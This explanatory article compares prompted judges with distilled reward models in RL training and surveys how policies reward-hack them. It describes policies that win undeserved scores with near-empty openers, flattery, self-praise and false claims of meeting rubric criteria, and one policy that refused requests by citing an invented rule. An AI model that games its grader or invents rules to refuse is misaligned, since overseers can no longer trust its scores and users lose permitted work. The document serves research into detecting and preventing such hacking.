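# Prompted judges and distilled reward models: which is exploited faster under optimization

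## What are a prompted judge and a distilled reward model, and how does a policy exploit them?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains one language model on the scores that another model gives its answers. Developers use it for tasks that no program can check, such as summarizing a post or answering a worried patient. People can grade these answers too, but *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, estimated that a language model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Because the score is only an estimate of quality, training a model to raise it can lead to poor answers that score well.

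The training runs in a loop. A prompt goes to the policy, which is the language model in training, and the policy writes one or more answers. A scorer gives each answer a number. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, so that high-scoring answers become likelier and low-scoring ones rarer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, puts the update in one line:

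Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives answer a to prompt s. The term after the dot is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good the answer was, and it is the only information about the answer's quality that the update uses. The update makes the answer more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative.

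### One prompt, two routes

Lee and colleagues trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts. Suppose that in one post, the writer's roommate has stopped paying rent and the writer wonders whether to tell the landlord.

In the prompted route, the policy writes summaries during training and a prompted judge grades each one immediately. The judge is a general language model with no special training in grading. It receives a written instruction, the post and the summary. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the instruction described the model as an expert rater and asked for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). They averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, rather than using the single score the model would have printed. For example, a judge that puts 70% on a 7 and 30% on an 8 yields 7.3. They then rescaled the average and used it as the reward.

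In the distilled route, the judge compares answers before reinforcement learning starts. Developers collect two summaries of each post, typically from the initial policy, and the judge indicates which is better. Lee and colleagues ran every pair twice with the order swapped, because the order affected the judge's choice. Their smallest model chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, and their largest did so in 18%. Averaging the two runs gave a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4. The developers then train a distilled reward model on the stored labels. This is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and answer. From then on, developers query only the reward model.

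The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It takes the probability that one answer beats another to depend only on the gap between their scores. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, the loss for one labeled pair is

L = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the reward model lowers this loss. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by two points. With a soft label of 0.6 to 0.4, the loss is an average over the two possible outcomes, weighted by those probabilities, and it is lowest when the favored answer leads by about 0.4. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a reward model's score is meaningful only when compared with another score.

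Lee and colleagues describe this fitting as a form of distillation, in which one model is trained to copy another's behavior, but the copy is only approximate. Their large judge agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs, and the reward model fitted to its labels agreed on 74.2%. With their smallest judge, the reward model agreed more often than the judge did, at 66.4% compared with 62.7%. The test sets differed, so the gaps deserve little weight, but a distilled reward model is clearly a separate grader, with errors that its judge may not share.

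### Fixed weights, and the exceptions

A prompted judge is sometimes described as "live" because it evaluates each new output under its instruction, while a distilled reward model extrapolates from verdicts on older outputs. Lee and colleagues argue that the reward model therefore goes stale as the policy's writing moves away from those outputs. Both scorers compute a new score for every new summary, but neither normally learns during training because their weights stay fixed. With fixed weights, a phrase that earns undeserved points early in training still earns them at the end, so the policy can exploit either scorer by repeating it.

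Some developers do update the scorer. In *DeepSeekMath*, a report on a mathematics model, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried retraining the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of the older data. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Cooper, a method that trains the policy and the reward model together.

### Trained judges and reference answers

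A trained judge falls between the two scorers. It is fine-tuned on grading labels but still gives its verdict as text. It takes instructions, like a prompted judge, and is shaped by a fixed set of labels, like a distilled reward model. The literature often doesn't distinguish trained judges from prompted ones. Lambert's chapter on "generative reward modeling" covers both general models that grade from a prompt and models built specifically to judge, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether a scorer was trained to grade.

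Scorers also differ in whether they see a reference answer. *VerifyBench* (2025), a test set for scorers, writes reference-free grading as R(q, r), a function of the question and the response, and reference-based grading as R(q, gt, r), where gt is the known correct answer. With gt, the scorer checks agreement instead of estimating quality. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a developer's report on a reasoning model, describes a system that uses references in two ways. If a true answer exists, the scorer grades the response's consistency with it on a five-step scale. Otherwise, the scorer compares the response with a reference and returns −1, 0 or 1.

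Reference answers can help both kinds of scorer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 1-to-10 grades from a prompted judge, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written marking criteria. The policy scored 23.9% when the judge had no reference answer and 31.7% when it had one. It scored 35.9% when the judge used a rubric, a checklist for the individual prompt that another model had written from the reference. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic conversation, made a similar comparison with a reward model that outputs a single number. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples without a reference and about 4,000 with one. An experiment that gave a reference to the prompted judge but not to the reward model would therefore measure the effect of the reference as well as the difference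 between the scorers.

### How one lucky sentence becomes a habit

Many current experiments turn scores into updates with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage, the Ψ of the update rule, is its score relative to the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

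Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, and Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) used four, with a fixed 14-billion-parameter judge that saw a reference answer. In an invented example, eight summaries of the roommate post score 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the summary with 9 gets an advantage of +2, the one with 7 gets +1, the two with 5 get 0, and the one with 2 gets −1.5.

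Now suppose that the summary with 9 deserved a 5, but the judge added four points because it ends with the sentence "This covers every key point of the post". The update pushes the policy hardest toward this summary. It also pushes less toward the best honest summary, the one with 7, which would have led the group with an advantage of about +1.9 instead of +1 if the boast had earned nothing. The policy didn't plan this. The sentence turned up by chance, and the update made it more likely to appear in the next group. Once all eight summaries include it, the four points raise every score and the mean equally, so they no longer affect the advantages. The scores still don't push the policy to drop the sentence, because a summary without it would lose four points relative to the others.

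A judge that overscores every answer by the same amount therefore does no harm under GRPO. Errors that favor some answers in a group over others do harm, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small ones. In a group that scores 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, the standard deviation is only 0.5, so a one-point lead earns +2, which took a four-point lead in the earlier example. Lambert discusses this bias toward groups with little spread, and a variant of GRPO drops the division to avoid it.

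### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for trained reward models, fixed rules and prompted judges, since each stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly at every step. Finding out when a proxy fails requires a better measure that the policy never trains on, called the gold reward.

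Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model for the gold reward as well, because enough human labels would have cost too much. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Policies trained against the proxies first gained gold reward and later lost it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The gold model has flaws of its own, so these experiments measure departure from a larger model's preferences, which may not match what people want.

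Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through flaws in the scorer, without raising quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = gold reward + bias + noise

The bias term covers whatever the judge systematically overrates, such as length, flattery or self-praise in an answer, and hacking is under way when the average bias term grows during training. The noise term is less dangerous. Gao and colleagues showed that if a proxy differs from gold only by independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for the proxy still raises gold, but by less than the score suggests. If gold and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of each apparent gain is real.

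The roommate summaries can show how a decline stays hidden. Suppose the boast always raises the judge's score by four points, summaries have a length limit, and a panel of careful readers supplies the gold reward on the same 1-to-10 scale. The figures are invented.

| Training step | Summaries with the boast | Gold reward | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 20% | 6.0 | 6.8 |
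| 400 | 80% | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| 600 | 100% | 4.5 | 8.5 |

The policy learns to summarize during the first 200 steps. After that, the boast appears in more summaries and displaces facts about the rent and the landlord, which lowers the gold reward below its starting point. A developer who watches only the last column sees steady improvement.

Ackermann and colleagues recorded a real collapse of this kind on grade-school math problems. Their judge was a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, and its prompt included the true answer. Training a policy of the same size on the judge's scores, with no safeguard, reduced its accuracy on test problems from 37.5% to 1.9%. The same policy reached 72.9% when it was trained with a simple rule that checked the final answer. In runs with a smaller policy, the judge's score climbed steeply while accuracy peaked early, and the answers filled up with stray brackets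 and invented HTML tags. The 1.9% comes from a single run with a weak judge, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a policy can exploit a judge even when the judge's prompt includes the true answer.

### The comparison to make

The question is which route's score diverges from quality sooner, and by how much, when both routes use the same source of judgment and the same policy. Developers rarely hold the source constant in practice. A distilled reward model needs its judge only once, so developers can use a large one, whereas a prompted judge has to grade every sample, which favors a small one. Lee and colleagues used their largest model to label pairs for most of their distilled runs and their smallest to grade directly. They also ran a matched pair, with the smallest model as the source of judgment in both routes, but they compared how well people liked the finished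 summaries. A route can produce the better summaries at the checkpoint its developers choose and still be the first to break down if training continues. Finding out when each route breaks down requires a gold reward throughout the run. It also requires a common scale, because a judge's 7.3 out of 10 and a reward model's unanchored number are in different units.

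## How is the speed of exploitation measured?

Researchers compare scorers by how much training a policy needs before it exploits them. They measure training in steps, KL divergence, scored samples, or hours and money. The scorer that appears to fail first can depend on which measure they use.

### Why the ranking depends on the unit

A step is one update of the policy's weights. Steps are the easiest unit to log, but their size varies between experiments. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) both trained small policies on math problems against prompted judges. The first scored 256 answers per step. The second scored 64, with a learning rate (the setting that scales each update) three times as high, so 100 steps is a different amount of training in each. Step size can also change within one experiment. When *Debate Training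 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) added a critic to the training loop, it also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its earlier value and gave the critic half of each batch. Part of any delay in exploitation, measured in steps, is therefore due to the policy training more slowly.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, however many steps it took. Researchers sample answers from the trained policy and average a log ratio of probabilities:

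KL = average of log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) )

Here π₀ is the starting policy. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the trained policy is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under π₀. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The rate also depends on the scorer. In Wang's first runs, policies needed 3 to 4.5 times as many steps to exploit a 7-billion-parameter judge as a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but only about 2.5 times the KL. Some of the KL may have little to do with quality. Under one judge from the Llama family, Wang's policies switched from ending with "####" and a number to ending with "The answer is", a phrasing common in Llama outputs, which adds KL whether or not the number is right.

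Counting scored samples corrects for differences in batch size. Lyu and colleagues also counted the answers in which a particular trick earned a reward. Tricks earned between 234 and 804 rewards before passing the threshold for exploitation. This narrower count reflects how exploitation is learned more directly, because updates reinforce only the tricks that earn rewards.

Speed can also be measured in hours and money, which matter most to whoever pays for the run. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), hosting a judge that reasons before grading took as many machines as training the policy, and a judge that compared answers in pairs took about six times as long as one that graded them singly. Exploitation can itself shorten a run. Lyu and colleagues' runs took 2.7 hours on average when a trick became dominant and shortened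 the answers, and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise.

Suppose a developer uses larger batches with a distilled reward model because its scores are cheap. These invented figures show where each scorer gives way:

| Training before exploitation | Prompted judge | Distilled reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 300 | 200 |
| Answers scored per step | 64 | 256 |
| Answers scored in total | 19,200 | 51,200 |
| KL divergence | 15 nats | 20 nats |
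| Hours | 30 | 10 |

The distilled reward model fails in fewer steps and hours, but the prompted judge fails after fewer samples and at a lower KL. The developer can use hours to decide when to start checking the outputs. Samples and KL are better measures of how much optimization each scorer can take.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for such measurements with models from the GPT-3 series. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against distilled reward models of different sizes and tracked the gold reward as they went. They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes n answers and the reward model's top choice becomes the output. For best-of-n, the KL follows directly from n:

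KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

A thousand answers correspond to about 6 nats and 60,000 to about 10. Gao and colleagues then wrote d for the square root of KL and fitted the gold reward gained since the start:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The α term describes the early gain, and the β term describes the loss that eventually overtakes it. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training, but an alternative without that flaw extrapolated worse.

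The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning:

R′(d) = α − β log d − β = 0

log d = α/β − 1

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Putting this back into the formula gives a peak height of βd. With invented values and α fixed at 1:

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| KL at the peak | 106 nats | 20 nats |
| Gold reward gained at the peak | 3.1 | 1.8 |

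Raising β by a third moves the peak to about a fifth of the original KL. At 106 nats, where the first policy peaks, the second has fallen back to 0.7. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), so the same change in β would move its peak only to 56% of the original KL. The exponential also makes forecasts for reinforcement learning less reliable, since a small error in β moves the predicted peak a long way.

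Gao and colleagues found that one value of α fitted their reinforcement learning runs at every reward-model size, while β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. The formula therefore predicts a later and higher peak for a larger reward model. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on these results, Lambert says that reinforcement learning uses about ten times as much KL as best-of-n for the same shape of curve. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is inadequate for comparing optimization methods. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, but that plot can't compare a judge and a reward model whose scores are on different scales. Using the same optimizer for both removes the main objection to KL, though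 format changes can still distort it.

### KL as a budget, and the 2026 revision

Developers also limit KL, by capping it or subtracting a penalty for it from the reward, so that optimization stops before the gold reward starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better gold reward at a given KL, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings.

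Their curves don't say how the budget should depend on the number of labels behind the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes a different form for the best attainable gain, here without its smaller constants:

gain ≈ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log M } )

Suppose gold reward follows a bell curve across possible answers, with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers then scores about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so each further gain takes many more draws. A KL budget of K nats lets a policy pick from roughly e^K answers, but M labeled comparisons can rank only about M of them, and the smaller number limits the gain. Optimizing beyond about log M nats therefore adds nothing and risks overoptimization. Log M is 6.4 nats for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels double the useful budget and raise the attainable gain by about 40%.

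In the experiments, the square root of log M accounted for 95–99% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a linear fit in M accounted for only 48–57%. Plain log M did nearly as well as its square root, and slightly better in two tests with noisy labels, so the evidence supports slow growth more strongly than this exact form. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning consumes KL much faster, so 12.6 nats isn't a safe stopping point for a GRPO run. The law also doesn't apply to a prompted judge, which has no M.

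### Counting a judge's mistakes

Both laws assume that the gold reward rises before it falls or levels off, which doesn't always happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other shapes, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found no rise and fall in best-of-n sampling up to 256 answers, about 4.5 nats, and had to look for it in reinforcement learning instead. In Wang's experiment, the judges accepted more and more answers, but no pairing of judge and policy raised average accuracy on unseen problems by more than four percentage points, which is too small a rise for the peak to be worth locating.

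When answers are simply right or wrong, researchers can count the judge's errors directly. Wang's measure is the fooled fraction:

fooled fraction = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is its value before training. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the fooled fraction is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, meaning that the rate has risen by half of the maximum possible increase. Onset is the first step at which the fraction reaches a threshold, 0.3 or 0.5, and stays there for a second five-step window. The plateau is the average fraction over steps 101 to 150. The fraction measures only deterioration during training, so a judge that accepted 90% of wrong answers throughout would score zero.

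Lyu and colleagues instead use an exploitation rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong, are accepted, and use one of 14 known tricks, such as answering with a lone bracket. Onset comes when this share has risen by five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. Their detectors skip any answer that contains real mathematical work. Most of the accepted wrong answers in Wang's runs were fluent solutions with a faulty step, so an exploitation rate would have missed nearly all of them. "Onset" can therefore refer to different events in different experiments.

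Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to correctness:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 50 are right. A judge that accepts 45 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.70. If it later accepts 48 right answers and 35 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.35.

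Unlike the fooled fraction, the coefficient also reflects good answers that the judge rejects. However, it can fall even when the judge is no easier to fool. For example, if the policy improves until 90 of 100 answers are right, and the judge still accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the coefficient falls from 0.70 to 0.56.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the judge's acceptance rate minus the policy's true accuracy. In one experiment, the judge accepted 94% of the policy's outputs but 20% were correct, a gap of 74 percentage points. This measure also depends on the policy, since a policy that is right 90% of the time can't produce a gap of more than 10 points.

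### Onset, depth and peak quality

A scorer that takes longer to exploit can still end up exploited more. Onset depends on how soon the policy finds something the scorer overrates, while the depth of the plateau depends on how many of the policy's wrong answers can eventually pass. Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached the 0.5 threshold around step 45 with a Llama judge, compared with step 37 with a Qwen judge of the same size, but its plateau was 0.80 with the Llama judge and 0.65 with the Qwen judge. A developer would therefore prefer the Llama judge for a short run and the Qwen judge for a longer one.

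The measured speed also depends on the threshold. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang's two policies reached 0.3 at about the same time, around steps 49 and 45, but the estimates for 0.5 were steps 192 and 90. Runs plateaued near 0.4, so whether one reached 0.5 was partly luck. Three of the larger policy's four runs reached 0.5, at steps 88, 90 and 51, and the fourth did not within 150 steps. Excluding the fourth run would make the judge look weaker than it was, so Wang's statistical model treats its onset as falling somewhere after step 150. With this much variation between runs, a twofold difference between two scorers means little if each has only one run.

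Peak quality is a third property. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the ratio α/β determines where the peak lies, and for a given ratio, β determines its height. A scorer with α = 1 and β = 0.4 and another with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 both peak at 20 nats, but optimizing against the first gains twice as much gold reward. A high peak helps only a developer who can tell when to stop, which requires correct answers to check against. Kenton and colleagues therefore report peak accuracy separately from how long it lasts.

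### When the policy fools the gold judge too

On open-ended tasks the gold reward usually comes from another model, which can also be fooled. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as their gold judge and fine-tuned smaller judges on its labels. Policies trained against judges without reasoning eventually lost gold reward while their training scores neared the maximum. Those trained against judges with reasoning earned high gold scores, but the researchers read the outputs and found that one 8-billion-parameter policy had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule against it and praise its own refusal. Rewriting the gold judge's prompt to target this behavior didn't stop it. GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate public benchmark, preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

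The reasoning judges in that experiment had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, the policies' gold scores fell in the usual way. The written reasoning may have made the judges better. It may also have given them the gold judge's blind spots, so that policies that learned to fool one also fooled the other. The invented refusals suggest this second explanation. If so, a gold judge is least able to detect exploitation of the scorers that most resemble it. A comparison of prompted judges and distilled reward models that uses a prompted general model as the gold judge could then favor the prompted judge, because those two are more likely to make the same mistakes.

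Choosing a gold judge from a different developer helps less than one might expect. Zhou trained a policy on its own model's verdicts on math answers, then showed the policy's wrong answers to other models. The share accepted by a Llama judge rose from 48% to 57%, and the share accepted by a judge from Google's Gemma family rose from 76% to 92%. Even when judges from three families all had to accept an answer, the share rose from 44% to 55%.

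Researchers have tried several ways to make the gold reward more reliable. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires three frontier models to agree on each criterion and calls the result a stronger reference, not ground truth. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* averages two gold reward models and repeats its main analysis with each model alone and with a judge. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized against only one. The other model can be used to detect errors specific to the first half of the data, but not biases shared by both halves. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges that its gold and proxy models come from the same family, so part of a measured gain could reflect agreement with the gold model rather than with people.

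Checking answers against a known solution avoids shared blind spots, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from mathematics, but these checks also make mistakes. Wang's first version recognized an answer only after the "####" marker. When some policies stopped writing the marker, it scored their correct answers as wrong and counted the judge's acceptance of them as errors. Wang loosened the rule and then read 300 accepted answers that the new version still scored as wrong. Seventeen were correct, and 12 of those came from a single pairing of judge and policy. Lyu and colleagues' checker agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 answers. Errors at this rate are less of a problem than a gold judge that a policy can persuade to accept wrong answers. However, developers need judges mainly for tasks that have no answer key, and speeds measured on math problems may not apply to those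 tasks.

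## What do policies write to win undeserved scores from prompted judges?

A prompted judge reads its instruction, the question and the policy's answer as one text, so anything in the answer can influence the verdict, including words that do nothing to answer the question. Researchers have reported five kinds of such writing that earn undeserved scores: near-empty answers, flattery and self-praise, claims that the answer meets the criteria, answers to an easier problem than the one set, and impressive formatting. Policies also earn undeserved scores with fluent solutions that contain a faulty step, but those are at least attempts at the task.

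Some of these patterns emerged in training. Researchers found others by probing, which means giving a judge a chosen text and recording its verdict. Even when probing reveals a weakness, a policy may not find it in training, because updates reinforce only what the policy already writes from time to time.

### Near-empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed into near-empty answers. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from Alibaba. It received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replied yes or no. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), and the KL divergence surged. Instead of solving problems, the policy wrote only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge consistently accepted.

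A hypothetical GRPO group shows how such a collapse can start. Of eight answers to a hard problem, two are right, five are wrong and one is a bare opener. If the judge accepts the opener, it gets the same advantage as the right answers, about +1.3, and the wrong ones get about −0.8. On a harder problem, where the other seven answers are all wrong, only the opener is rewarded, and its advantage is about +2.6. The policy can therefore earn reward with the opener on every problem, including those it can't solve.

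Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten strings: three English openers, three translations of "Solution", a blank space and three single punctuation marks. None of these strings answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The questions came from two general sets (Multi-subject and NaturalReasoning) and three mathematics sets, which cover grade-school (GSM8K), high-school (MATH) and competition (AIME) problems. The table gives the average false-positive rate over the ten strings, in percent. The last column gives the highest rate that any one string reached on any set.

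| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural­Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompted** | | | | | | |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
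| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| **Trained** | | | | | | |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Acceptance rates vary widely around these averages, both between strings and between subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of MATH problems but to almost none of the Multi-subject questions. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems and "Solution" on 0.1%. A developer who tests a judge with only a few strings can easily miss the one that works. A judge that grades ordinary answers well can still accept these strings. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on real attempts agreed closely with human verdicts, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement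 and 0 is no more than chance).

Multi-sub RM is Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B. Averaged over the five sets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the near-empty answers and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6%, but Multi-sub RM accepted only 1.1%. The larger model's weakness didn't carry over, probably because the training verdicts mostly concerned real attempts at an answer and so included few of the mistakes that the larger model makes on empty ones. However, ten probes are a much weaker test than a policy in training, and Multi-sub RM may have other flaws that these probes don't trigger.

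The exact wording of an empty response isn't essential, since GPT-4o also accepted "mental process", a near-synonym of one of the openers, on 16.1% of GSM8K problems. The judge may be solving the problem itself, matching its own result to the reference, and crediting the response with the match. Two of Zhao and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge nothing to solve, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. They also tried telling the judge to reason before answering and taking the majority of five verdicts. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K, where a model of its size can solve most problems, but left it near 4% on AIME, where it can solve few.

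The explanation doesn't account for all the results. Llama 3 70B accepted near-empty answers more often on AIME than on GSM8K, although it can solve far fewer AIME problems. On NaturalReasoning, removing the question lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. In many tasks, the question also can't be removed, because the judge needs it to tell whether a response is relevant.

### Flattery and self-praise

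A person can easily spot a near-empty answer, but flattery and self-praise can appear in otherwise reasonable answers. Much of what is known about these two tactics comes from the rules developers wrote to stop them.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on creative and emotional tasks, with rewards from more than 10,000 rubrics. They found that policies gamed the scores through sycophancy, pleasing the reader instead of answering well. They then added "defense rubrics" that deduct points for such behavior.

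Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, wrote two bans for Kimi K2, a model it released in 2025. For open-ended tasks, Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own answers against a list of criteria. Under the bans, an answer must not open with a compliment to the user or the question, or include any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request. This grader was a trained judge, since Moonshot fine-tuned it on preference data and kept updating it during reinforcement learning with results from tasks that have checkable answers.

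The bans on compliments and self-justification address different weaknesses. One of Moonshot's main criteria was conversational engagement, and a compliment is an easy way to seem engaged. Self-justification influences the judge more directly, because the judge has to base its verdict on reasons found in the text, and a sentence explaining why the answer succeeds supplies one. That sentence would not affect a program that checks only the final number, but it is part of the input that a language model grades.

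Such bans can create a new bias toward confident answers, so a policy that can't gain points by praising itself may still gain them by sounding sure. Moonshot's rules also discouraged disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the company warned that its criteria could favor confident answers to questions that call for doubt.

A ban is evidence that developers thought a behavior was worth preventing, but not of how often it occurred. Reports from other training runs add evidence that policies learn self-praise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites work by He and colleagues, whose policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policy praised its own refusals. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies such behavior in a controlled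 setting by deliberately giving a judge known biases.

### Claims that the answer meets the criteria

Self-praise becomes more effective when it matches the grading criteria. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured this in a policy that they trained on science questions. Their judge, Qwen3-32B, marked each criterion in a rubric as met or not met, and the reward was the share of available points:

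R = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where the lower sum includes only positive weights

Here wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and gⱼ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. One question is how the pH of water depends on temperature. Its rubric gives 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that the reaction behind this absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with its temperature. If these were the only criteria, an answer that met the first two would score 19/23, or 0.83.

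Each criterion describes the response, so a policy can echo it in a claim about its own response. By step 600, a search for keywords and phrases flagged such claims in 75.2% of the policy's responses. Given a prompt for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. It never gave the derivation, but the judge awarded a perfect 1.0. A policy trained with a different recipe wrote out formulas for the same prompt and received 0.648.

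Wang and colleagues then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged responses under a stricter instruction to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for every criterion about content. The average score over all 4,096 responses, flagged or not, fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A final check removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer, which lowered the average to 0.40.

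The judge's weights were the same both times, so much of the failure came from the original instruction, which asked for a true or false on each criterion and forbade explanations. Qwen3-32B could often recognize an unsupported claim when the prompt told it to look for one. The stricter instruction may still be exploitable in training, because this policy had learned to satisfy the old instruction, and one trained against the new instruction could find a different way to win undeserved scores.

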